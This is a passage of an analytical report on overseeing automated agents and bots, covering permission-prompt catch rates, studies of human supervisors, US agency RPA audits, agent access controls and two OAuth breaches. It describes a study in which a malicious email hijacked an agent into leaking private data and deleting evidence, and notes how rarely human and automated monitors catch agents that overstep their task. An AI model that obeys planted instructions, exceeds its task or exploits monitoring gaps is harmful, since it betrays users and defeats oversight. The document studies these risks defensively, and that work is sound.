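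### When a prompt costs more than it saves

A prompt is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than it costs to answer. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and a harmful action costs $500 on average. Each unreviewed request then has an expected cost of $1. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour and she spends six seconds on a prompt, the prompt costs 10 cents. The table is based on Anthropic's catch rates and the simplifying assumptions that every check costs the same and never blocks a safe action.

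| Who checks | Catch rate | Loss prevented per request | Share of requests that must be harmful for a 10-cent check to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 89 cents | 1 in 4,450 |
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 17 cents | 1 in 850 |
| Person, on average | 13.6% | 14 cents | 1 in 680 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | 5 cents | 1 in 250 |
| Person, in addition to the automated reviewer | 0.6% | 0.6 cents | 1 in 28 |

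On these figures, a prompt is worth answering at the start of a session, but after 50 others it costs twice what it saves. If the automated reviewer is already running, also asking the developer costs 10 cents to prevent about half a cent of harm.

Asking the developer as well can be worthwhile when the possible loss is larger. If a harmful command would cost $100,000, asking her prevents more than a dollar of harm per request, even though she catches only six more in 1,053. So Anthropic's figures are compatible with its advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

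The developer could also read each prompt more carefully. If she spent 30 seconds on each one, it would cost 50 cents per prompt, and she would have to catch at least half of the harmful requests to break even. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which verification already took 22.4% of session time.

### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default. Anthropic recorded the approvals, but the comparison depends on which dangerous commands the testers saw, and Anthropic does not list them. The reviewer may also do somewhat worse in practice. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the reviewer missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had gone too far, which means it caught 83%.

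The testers had little to lose because they were not working in their own code. Someone who thinks a test environment is disposable may approve a deletion without being careless. A developer whose only copy of a month's work is in the folder has a much better reason to read the prompt. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands, since Anthropic's article calls them professional testers but its chart caption calls them developers.

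Other conditions should have made the task easier than real work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. Many harmful requests in real projects look routine, like the setup script whose prompt did not show what it would run.

The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects. But developers would have to catch about six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match even the lower figure for the automated reviewer. Having something to lose might double or triple the testers' catch rate, but the automated reviewer would still catch more.

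### Recognising danger when looking for it

Lack of knowledge probably explains only part of the result. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a computer, so they did about as well on those as the automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment.

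The players knew that the game was testing them, and about 34% of the commands were threats. People who expect a third of commands to be dangerous read them differently from people who have just seen 50 harmless ones in a row, and they have more reason to refuse. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. If one command in 500 were harmful, a person who blocked one in five safe commands would wrongly refuse about 100 for each harmful one they received. Few people would tolerate using an agent that way, so the game probably shows what people can recognise more than what they would refuse at work.

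### Supervisors who miss errors and manipulation

Other researchers have tested people who supervise agents on realistic tasks, where the danger is harder to see than a destructive command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The programmers were told beforehand that the checks covered only the basics, but they still fixed only 28 of 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

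Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact percentages mean little. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, which counts against the idea that experienced users can safely approve less because they have learned when to step in.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In two other tasks, the agent's code openly failed the checks. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a sound task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a user's caution after an agent's mistake may fade long before its next mistake.

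People notice even less when an attacker has taken control of the agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used an agent for everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without knowing that the researchers had compromised it. In one task, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Among people who had seen only a general notice about risks, 8.6% reported anything unusual afterwards. Stronger warnings raised this to 20–25%.

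These rates measure how often participants noticed something wrong, not how often they refused a harmful action. A participant who noticed nothing may never have had a clear chance to stop the attack. Every task contained an attack, so the results don't show how often people would have found something odd about an agent that was working properly. Li and colleagues also give two different sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison between warnings less certain. Still, the low rate under the general notice is hard to reconcile with how participants saw themselves. About three quarters had said they often checked an AI's output, and a similar share were confident they could spot problems.

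Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that supervising an agent can help people avoid manipulative website designs. They built websites with 16 such designs, including boxes that were already ticked and charges that appeared late. Each of 22 people did half of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing the other half. They could let a recording continue or reject what the agent was doing. The paper's table shows that avoidance improved with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed the same in four and declined in two, although Tang and colleagues write that it improved in 14. Averaged over all 16, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% as supervisors.

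The agent may explain much of the supervisors' success. When the researchers first tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on those 11, but only 54% of the time on the other five, where the agent relied on them. People who worked alone avoided the manipulation on those five 33% of the time. Only 10 to 12 people saw each design in each condition, so these averages are rough.

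Supervisors also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than people who worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked. Supervisors often avoided manipulation by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This works only if the agent's behaviour looks odd.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts. This could be because people pay attention when a decision seems worth their time, or because plans more often need changing.

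Users can judge an agent's plan more easily than its commands, because the plan describes the work in terms of a goal they already know. To judge a command, they have to know what it will do to their computer. They also see far fewer plans than commands.

Developers' accounts of when they want to be involved fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task were more likely to want it to pause over ambiguous instructions (66%, compared with 40% of the others). Having stepped in over a risky command was not significantly associated with wanting any type of pause. Developers seem to want checks where they have seen agents go wrong, and most have probably seen agents misunderstand tasks far more often than delete databases.

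But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions. Users may reject plans over taste and approve dangerous ones, and a sound plan can still lead to a harmful command. For example, "Remove the duplicate files" is a reasonable step, but the agent may then delete the wrong files.

A reasonable plan can make people less likely to notice errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of an agent that searches the web, each with 12 people. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The third study compared the usual list of the agent's steps with a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and half of the answers were wrong.

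They judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from no longer rejecting two correct answers. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6. The study was so small that chance could hide a modest benefit. The higher confidence is still a concern, because people who feel sure are less likely to check again.

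In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly less likely than others to approve an agent's actions without close review. But those who read the line-by-line record of changes were less likely to do so for four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may be more careful people, or having something concrete to inspect may help.

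### A field experiment that would settle it

To find out which harmful requests people catch when their own work is at stake, researchers would have to plant some in real projects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a safe way to do this, which it calls habituation testing. The method is to show reviewers incorrect proposals that the software intercepts before they can take effect, and to record whether the reviewers detect them.

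Developers could agree in advance to receive requests to approve harmful actions at unannounced times over several months. Some requests should be plainly destructive, and others should go beyond the task in a less obvious way, such as reading a colleague's private files. The software would block each action whatever the developer answered, then tell her about it. When she decided, she would believe that approval might have real consequences for her, which Anthropic's testers had little reason to believe. Knowing about the experiment might make her more careful at first, so the later months would be more informative.

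The researchers should randomly assign developers to approve either every action or only the riskiest few, to isolate the effect of frequent prompts. They should also plant unusual but safe requests to measure wrongful refusals, and have the automated reviewer judge every planted request without acting on it. This would produce the same two-by-two table as Anthropic's experiment, but for real work.

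The experiment would not have to be very large. If the true catch rates were 17% with few prompts and 5% with many, about 110 planted requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 220 developers could reach that total in a month by giving each developer one planted request. Detecting a smaller difference would take more people or more time.

Under the hypothetical figures above, a prompt is worthwhile if people catch more than 10% of harmful requests. If developers caught half of them in their own projects, Anthropic's 13.6% result would mostly reflect the test environment, and there would be a good case for keeping prompts. If they caught only 5% with their own work at risk, the prompts would take more time than the protection was worth.

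## How firms chose and supervised robotic process automation

Organisations ought to match authority to risk better than individuals do. The physiotherapist decides alone, between patients, what her assistant may do. A large firm or government agency that sets up an RPA bot has a budget, written rules, a security office that must approve the bot, and auditors who check whether staff followed the rules.

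Much of the public evidence comes from US federal agencies, whose guidance and audits anyone can read.

### How a bot gets its authority

The Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of government staff who work on RPA, describes the usual steps in its *RPA Program Playbook* (2020). Suppose an agency wants a bot to copy suppliers' invoices from email into its accounting system.

Staff first have to choose which task to automate. The Community suggests scoring each candidate 1, 3, 7 or 9 on three factors. Impact counts three times, suitability twice and fit with the agency's strategy once. Suitability includes how repetitive and stable the task is. Impact means gains such as hours saved and greater accuracy, and the impact score isn't reduced for the harm a faulty bot could do.

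An invoice bot with scores of 7, 7 and 9 would get 48 points out of 54. A bot that changes suppliers' bank details could also get 48, although one wrong rule might send payments to the wrong accounts. Sensitive data can lower a bot's suitability score, but with a 3 for suitability the bank-details bot would still get 40 points, 10 more than a harmless bot with scores of 7, 7 and 3.

Staff then write a process design document that lists the bot's steps down to single keystrokes. Before granting access, the people responsible for each computer system can read exactly what the bot will do there. An OAuth consent screen gives the physiotherapist far less detail. The security office may also ask for a questionnaire, a privacy assessment and a video of the bot at work.

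The agency also has to decide whether someone will be present when the bot runs. An employee starts an attended bot, which normally uses that employee's login. An unattended bot starts on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new file arriving, and needs its own login.

If the invoice bot uses the accounts clerk's login, the system's records may not show whether the bot or the clerk took an action. Giving the bot its own login lets administrators limit it to the access it needs (least privilege) and revoke that access without locking out the clerk. The Community also recommends dividing duties among bots as agencies do among people, so that no single bot can enter, approve and pay an invoice. But nobody is there to notice an unattended bot's mistakes, so narrower access may come with less supervision.

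In 2019 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to give automated tools digital identities that are "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". Agencies also had to be able to revoke and destroy the tools' credentials.

If the task changes after launch, the office that uses the bot requests a change, and everyone concerned approves it and signs an amended design document. The agency may also require staff to recertify the bot every year. The Community's chapter on operations covers repairs, licences and scheduling but includes no step for retiring a bot.

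### What firms look for in a process

Researchers have asked practitioners how to choose processes for RPA. Beetz and Riedl (2019), in *Robotic Process Automation*, combined a literature review with six expert interviews to produce a three-step model with 14 criteria, which they tried out in two case studies. Farinha, Pereira and Almeida (2023), in *A framework to support Robotic process automation*, used a larger panel. They collected criteria from 46 articles and from 34 RPA developers and analysts, then had the panel rate the criteria in two further rounds. The panel kept 32, including these:

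| Criterion | Rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1 | Whether automation is doable |
| Accurate process description | 2 | Whether clear documentation exists |
| Input and output data | 3 | Whether the data is structured and digital |
| Data security | 5 (tied) | Whether data handling follows good security practice |
| Savings | 7 (tied) | What the firm would gain |
| Human error | 15 | How many mistakes the process has |
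| Predictability of outcomes | 24 (tied) | Whether results are predictable |
| Automation type | 27 | Whether the bot would be attended or unattended |

None of the 32 criteria measures the loss if a bot's mistake causes harm, which is L in the decision rule used earlier. Data security comes closest, but a bot can follow every security rule and still pay the wrong supplier. Human error counts as a reason to automate, since a bot applies the same rule every time. The criteria do cover savings, which are part of the benefit, B, and they favor stable processes with predictable results, which lowers the probability of harm, p.

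The experts mentioned data security only twice when answering an open question, compared with 17 times for savings. They ranked data security much higher once they saw it on a list. They may not have thought of it at first, although they also mentioned feasibility only three times and ranked it first.

Data security ranks high among the criteria Farinha and colleagues use to score processes, but it has little influence on the total. They weight each criterion by its rank, from 0.32 for the first to 0.01 for the last. Data security gets 0.28, so moving from the best rating to the worst would lower a process's score by only about 4% of the maximum.

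In a test of the list, an expert in each of six organisations ranked three processes for automation. The list produced the same order in five of the six. That is good evidence that the list reflects how practitioners choose, but it doesn't show whether the bots they chose were safe.

It may be safe to leave harm out of the selection stage if someone considers it before approving the bot. The Community recommends more scrutiny for a bot that moves data between two financial systems than for one that sends status notifications. It also recommends considering the security rating of the systems involved. This guidance ties approval to risk, but it doesn't show whether agencies follow it in practice or keep supervising bots after approval.

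### How federal agencies adopted bots

The number of RPA automations at federal agencies rose from 219 in the 2019 financial year to 460 in 2020, across 23 programmes, according to Route Fifty's *RPA takes root as agencies use cases grow*. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *The State of Federal RPA* (2021) gives the 2021 total as 1,001 in its text and 1,003 in a chart. Agencies estimated that these automations freed about 1.5 million hours of work a year.

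The 2021 total covers 49 programmes, with an average of about 20 automations each. The average was the same the year before, so much of the growth may have come from counting more programmes. Ten of the 49 were still running pilots.

In the 2021 survey, 37 of these 49 programmes (76%) had not given their bots separate identities. Their bots used employees' credentials or none, and the Federal RPA Community of Practice calls both methods less secure. The other 12 programmes used separate bot credentials, alone or alongside employees' credentials. The White House had told agencies two years earlier to make bots' identities distinguishable.

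Programmes in the 76% weren't necessarily careless, because an attended bot can reasonably use the login of the person supervising it. Auditors at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) recommended this arrangement. The survey also doesn't break down its results by risk, so a programme that used borrowed logins to copy public data would count the same as one that used them to change payroll records.

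The Community's maturity score gave agencies little reason to limit their use of bots. Half of its 100 points depended on the number of bots and the hours saved. Only ten were for security and technology, and to get all ten a programme had to run at least 75% of its automations unattended. An agency could therefore lose points by having people attend its riskiest bots. But unattended bots often run on central platforms that keep better records, so a high score could also indicate better control.

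### Security rules that an agency did not follow

The General Services Administration (GSA), which founded the Community of Practice, had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones by December 2022. GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog within the agency, audited the bots' security in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The audit found that staff had not followed several of the agency's own rules, and that managers had then removed or weakened those rules.

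| What the policy required | What auditors found | What GSA did |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring to show when a bot read or moved more data than authorised | GSA never developed it | Removed the requirement |
| Weekly reviews of activity logs by the employees who ran the bots | These employees never had access to the logs | Removed the requirement |
| A full review of each bot every year | Staff did not complete the reviews | Removed the requirement |
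| Security plans that covered bots' access to each system | None of 16 plans met the requirement, and seven did not mention bots | Made it a suggestion, then agreed to restore it |

RPA managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. Managers removed them in response to the auditors' questions, without first assessing which controls the bots needed. If the requirements were unrealistic, removing them could be sensible, since a rule that nobody follows gives no protection. But managers could have made a smaller change, either by giving employees access to the logs or by keeping weekly reviews only for bots that handled sensitive data.

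The agency also left access open after retiring bots. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, the employees who run them, and 55 kept their access for more than 14 days. Seven custodians kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that had handled personal information such as social security numbers. The programme's director said GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers. When GSA set up the programme, nobody had considered how to retire a bot.

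GSA accepted all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It said its policy required staff to notify account managers within 14 days, not to remove access by then. This weakens the figure of 55 out of 56, because some of those cases may have missed the deadline only under the auditors' reading of the policy, but it does not excuse a delay of ten months. GSA also said that disabling a retired bot reduced the risk. That is true of the bot itself, but custodians and developers could still have had access to the underlying systems.

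The agency also rejected the auditors' warning that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, saying its controls made this technically impossible. The auditors replied that the warning described a general risk of RPA and was not one of their findings. They reported no case of a bot destroying data or anyone misusing the leftover access.

GSA's written policy did not prevent a mistake similar to that of Google users who forget their connected apps. Those seven custodians kept their access for longer than Google's six-month limit on unused apps. As an organisation, GSA had the advantage that auditors eventually checked. Eight custodians still had access at the time, and managers removed it promptly when the auditors told them.

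The audit's figures on access for retired bots are complete because the auditors examined all 24. For the security plans, they picked 20 active bots by judgement, and these used 16 of the 21 systems that bots used. The auditors found a failure in all 16, which is unlikely to be chance, but the result can't be projected to the other five.

### Savings that agencies had not measured

Whether weekly reviews were worthwhile depends partly on how much time the bots saved. If each review took 15 minutes, checking 119 bots every week would take about 1,550 hours a year. GSA had reported that its bots freed more than 240,000 hours a year, so the reviews would have used less than 1% of the time saved.

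But GSA did not know how much its bots saved. In a 2023 audit, its inspector general found that the agency had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots, and called the 240,000-hour figure inaccurate and unreliable. GSA had not tracked each bot's cost either. A Treasury inspector general's audit of the tax agency's RPA programme, published by Tax Notes, also found detailed cost data missing.

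The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported that it had 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2023) compared the claimed savings with what users reported and found seven bots in use, saving 1,015 hours, or 7% of the claim. Offices had abandoned two of the other seven bots without ever using them, and had not started using three that developers had finished. The remaining two worked with another bot as part of a single process, so HUD had counted one bot as three.

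HUD's technology office had relied on offices' early estimates and had no process for measuring the results. One bot that the department expected to save 2,100 hours a year saved 24.

An error of this size can reverse the decision to grant a bot authority. Suppose an hour of work is worth $50 and the expected loss from the bot's mistakes is $5,000 a year. If the bot saves 2,100 hours, the benefit is $105,000 and its access is easy to justify. If it saves only 24 hours, the benefit is $1,200 and the agency should withdraw its access, even though the risk is the same.

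A bot can cost more to build than it saves. HUD spent at least $489,885 on a bot it expected to save 100 hours a year. Even if the bot worked perfectly for ten years, each hour saved would cost about $490. According to the trade publication Federal Times, HUD also spent at least $104,800 on a bot to send notification emails, and officials later judged the bot no more useful than the mail merge function they already had.

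HUD also delegated too little in some cases. If offices had used the three finished bots and saved as much time as they expected, the total time saved would have roughly doubled to 2,091 hours. Staff shortages may explain some of the waste. Only two employees managed the programme, alongside other duties, and the department stopped funding its main RPA contract in March 2022.

HUD OIG also found weaknesses in HUD's security. It recommended keeping central records of what bots did and regularly reviewing access to remove people who no longer needed it. HUD therefore shared at least part of GSA's access problem, although the two agencies had very different numbers of bots.

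GSA has since corrected the problems with its savings figures. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded that the agency had taken appropriate action on the 2023 audit and needed to do nothing more. The auditors reviewed documents and did limited testing but did not publish a new estimate of the hours saved.

The follow-up did not cover the security audit. An undated GSA OIG entry lists four of that audit's seven recommendations as open, including those for a full assessment of the RPA security policy and a way to enforce it.

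### What would show how typical firms do

GSA and HUD are not a random sample of organisations. Auditors tend to look where they expect risk, and they report failures in more detail than controls that work. GSA was also one of the government's leading users of RPA, so lack of interest or experience doesn't explain its lapses. A private bank might supervise bots more closely because it would bear the losses, and a small firm might have no written policy for an auditor to test.

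Audits also measure whether staff follow rules, not whether authority matches risk. An agency with strict rules can fail an audit while supervising its bots better than an agency with hardly any. Removing the three monitoring requirements meant that GSA could no longer violate them, but it didn't make the bots safer. The access figures also can't show whether GSA was more careless with bots than with people, because the audit doesn't report how long GSA takes to remove access when employees change jobs.

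A better study would draw a random sample of bots from many organisations and compare the bots with one another. For each bot, researchers would record:

- what it can access and what its task needs
- whether it has its own login
- how often someone reviews its work
- how long people keep access after its retirement

To test whether organisations match authority to risk, a study could check whether more dangerous bots have narrower access and closer supervision. People who know the business, but not how the firm supervises the bot, would estimate the damage each bot could do. If 70% of high-risk bots and 50% of low-risk ones had weekly reviews, a sample of about 95 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The federal government alone had enough bots in 2021 for a study of that size.

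The researchers could also ask the same questions about employees who do similar work by hand, which would show whether firms supervise bots less closely than people with the same access. To compare firms with individuals, they could measure how long each leaves unused access in place, separately for harmless and sensitive data.

GSA could start to check whether it matched its effort to risk by using records it already has. It knows when it retired each of the 24 bots and, in most cases, when it removed the custodians' access. If it matched effort to risk, it would have removed access soonest for the bots that handled personal information. The auditors' two published examples both involved such bots, and custodians kept access for over four months in one case and almost ten in the other. But the auditors may have picked those examples because they were alarming, so GSA would need the full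 list to tell whether it treated sensitive bots differently.

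## What firms allow AI agents to do, and the rules that bind them

Federal agencies could read a list of a bot's steps, down to the keystroke, before approving it. A firm that deploys an AI agent has no such list, so it has to set limits without knowing which steps the agent will choose. Several people influence those limits, and a choice that suits one of them can be bad for the firm.

### Who decides inside a firm

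Suppose the physiotherapist works for a chain of clinics whose receptionists want an AI assistant to handle appointments. A receptionist may be able to connect an app to her work account herself, or the clinic manager may choose one for the whole team. The chain's security office decides which apps staff may connect and what agents may do without asking. The supplier decides what access its app requests and what the default settings are.

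The receptionist benefits from the time saved, but the chain pays for most of the harm. If the assistant saves $100 worth of work a month and its access carries an expected loss of $300, the chain would be better off without it. But the receptionist has a good reason to connect it if she would bear only $5 of that loss.

The security office gets the blame for a breach but little credit for shorter queues at the desk, so it may refuse an assistant that would save $400 a month at an expected loss of $100. The supplier earns more when customers use its agent for more tasks, which often requires more access. The same firm can therefore give agents too much authority where employees decide and too little where the security office decides.

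Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a conflict over Claude Code's permission prompts at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Engineers hated approving the prompts, but skipping them was too dangerous to allow for security and legal reasons. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which has its own automated reviewer. The compromise could satisfy both sides only if they agreed on which actions were sensitive, and Vorwerck does not report who decided that.

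### Controls on an agent's access

For the chain of clinics, the controls on an appointment assistant might work as follows.

1. An administrator lists the apps that staff may connect to their work accounts. Any other app needs the security office's approval, even if a receptionist agrees to its consent screen.
2. The security office sets managed defaults, which are standing rules that staff cannot change. It might let the assistant read the calendar, require approval for emails to insurers and forbid it to delete records.
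3. The administrator gives the assistant its own identity instead of a receptionist's login. NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them.
4. The clinic's systems issue credentials that expire soon, perhaps after an hour or at the end of a task.
5. The systems log what the assistant did and on whose behalf.
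6. Every few months, the manager and the security office review the assistant's access and remove whatever it no longer needs.

*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, goes further on identity by proposing that each agent have a short-lived identity tied to facts a computer can verify, such as the signature of its current code and model. The clinic's systems would check these facts before every critical operation. If someone had altered the assistant, the check should fail and the clinic could cut it off. But an unaltered assistant that misread an email and sent a diagnosis to the wrong patient would still pass the check.

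Logs and access reviews mostly help after something has gone wrong, so limits set in advance matter more for actions that nobody can undo. Those limits are also the hardest to set for an AI agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a firm can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. If the clinic grants only what the assistant needs on a normal day, the assistant will fail on unusual requests, but if the clinic covers every request it can imagine, the assistant will hold access it almost never uses. The clinic could instead grant the unusual access for a single task and let it expire, although somebody would then have to approve each extension.

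Booth and colleagues also raise the problem of combined data. A receptionist may be allowed to see room bookings and unpaid invoices, neither of which names a patient's condition. An agent that reads both could work out who is having treatment after surgery. Checking each source separately would not reveal the problem, because the receptionist has permission to see both.

### Three firms that Anthropic chose

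Besides Nuro, Vorwerck's article covers Gusto, which serves small businesses, and Garner Health, a healthcare technology company. Anthropic selected and published these examples in August 2026 to promote auto mode, so they are a sample of satisfied customers rather than of typical firms. The article reports no serious mistakes by their agents.

| Firm | Limits on agents | When people check more closely |
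|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it | Zhou reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out |
| Gusto | A central gateway inspects prompts and limits which outside tools agents can use | One engineer checks each action on live systems by hand |
| Garner Health | Standard workflows, with records of what agents do | A manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people |

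All three firms combine fixed limits with an automated reviewer, and people step in for some of the actions that are hardest to undo. Good calibration should look like this, but at Nuro and Gusto the closer checks depend on individual engineers remembering to change modes. Garner's rule about messages is a setting, so it applies even when people are busy, though Vorwerck doesn't say clearly whether it covers the whole company or only the manager's own agent.

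As agents do more work, it becomes harder to rely on people to watch what they do. Martin Emde, a Gusto engineer, had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December, or roughly ten a day, including jobs that run unattended. Zhou once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and in the morning found three proposed code changes, which he could judge before accepting. His team gives such agents tasks with measurable results, which it can use to check whether the agent improved the software but not which files it read overnight.

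Gusto found that auto mode had refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Vorwerck calls evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work" without slowing down legitimate tasks. But like the approval rates of Claude Code users, this figure doesn't separate correct decisions from mistaken ones, so it isn't enough by itself to support that claim. A second Gusto engineer found that the refusals he received made sense, but he could not have noticed harmful actions that the reviewer let through.

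Garner gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to its main systems for sales, customer support and data. The company encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. The manager, Evan Magnussen, said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without records of what the agents did. Such records make supervision possible, but Vorwerck does not report how often anyone at Garner reads them.

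### How common such controls are

Three selected customers can't show what share of firms restrict, review or even list their agents' access. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official said the US government did not yet have a single system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, though individual agencies may have had their own.

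A survey of firms could easily miss the riskiest agents. A head of security may truthfully say that the firm keeps an inventory of agents, even though employees have connected apps she has never heard of. Firms that choose to respond may also be more interested in security than those that don't. Surveys by security vendors need particular care because alarming results can help vendors sell their products. A firm's report that it has a policy also means little unless the survey asks whether the policy covers every agent and when someone last checked.

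Account records would be more reliable than opinions. An administrator can look up which outside apps have access to the firm's accounts and compare them with the list of approved apps. Researchers could ask a random sample of firms to do this and report what share of the apps had been approved, what share had more access than their task needed, and what share nobody had used for six months. Measuring calibration would require separate figures for sensitive and harmless data.

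### Two breaches through connected apps

Attackers can misuse an agent's authority even if the agent never makes a mistake. Drift is a chat agent that firms put on their websites. Its supplier, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to those firms' other systems, including Salesforce, where many keep sales and support records.

The security firm Mandiant found that attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They then entered Drift's cloud systems, took customers' OAuth tokens and used them to read the customers' data.

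Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce lasted at least from 8 to 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

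Cloudflare (2025), a customer's report of the breach, shows how little time there was to react. The attackers entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and explored it over several days. On 17 August, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned that it was affected on 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

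Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its connected services every week. About four and a half days passed between the attackers' first login and the theft, so a weekly replacement on a randomly chosen day would have had at most about a 65% chance of preventing it. The chance could have been lower, because the attackers could have moved faster, or stolen the new credential too if they still had access to Drift's systems.

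Narrower access would have been more dependable. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which does not obviously require permission to copy every support case. Limits can help, as Google found with a related integration, Drift Email. The attackers also took tokens for Drift Email and read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, they could not have reached any other accounts in the same firms, because only those few had connected to Drift.

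Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, traces its breach to Context.ai, a small AI company whose product a Vercel employee had chosen to use (Vercel, 2026). The attackers took over the employee's work Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and some of Vercel's internal systems. They could then read settings that customers had stored on Vercel without marking them as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and access keys.

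Vercel's statement does not mention how much access the employee had granted. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this access to the company's Google accounts. Each company had an interest in pointing to weaknesses in the other's security, but they agree that the attack started at Context.ai. Neither explains how access through an app led to control of the employee's whole account.

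The table compares how much each control might have helped, judging from the companies' accounts.

| Control | Salesloft Drift | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved apps | Little, because firms had chosen to use Drift | A lot, if it had blocked the employee's grant |
| Narrower access | A lot, by limiting what attackers could copy | Probably a lot, though the link to the account takeover is unclear |
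| Short-lived credentials | Some, unless attackers could steal new ones | Some, with the same limit |
| Approval of each agent action | None, because attackers used the tokens directly | Probably none, for the same reason |
| Logs | Helped Cloudflare reconstruct the theft | Helped Vercel find more affected accounts |

Permission prompts would not have helped here, however carefully people read them, because the outcome depended on what access the apps held before the attack. The Vercel case supports both the view that people grant too much access and the view that platforms and administrators set the limits, since the employee accepted a broad request that better settings could have blocked.

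The two breaches are stronger evidence against giving such apps unnecessary access than against connecting them at all. A firm loses nothing by removing permissions that an app never needs. But a firm that used Drift for years may have gained more from it than it lost in August 2025, and the public accounts give no figure for either, so neither breach shows that connecting such apps is usually a mistake.

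### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to making calibration a legal duty. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

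The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

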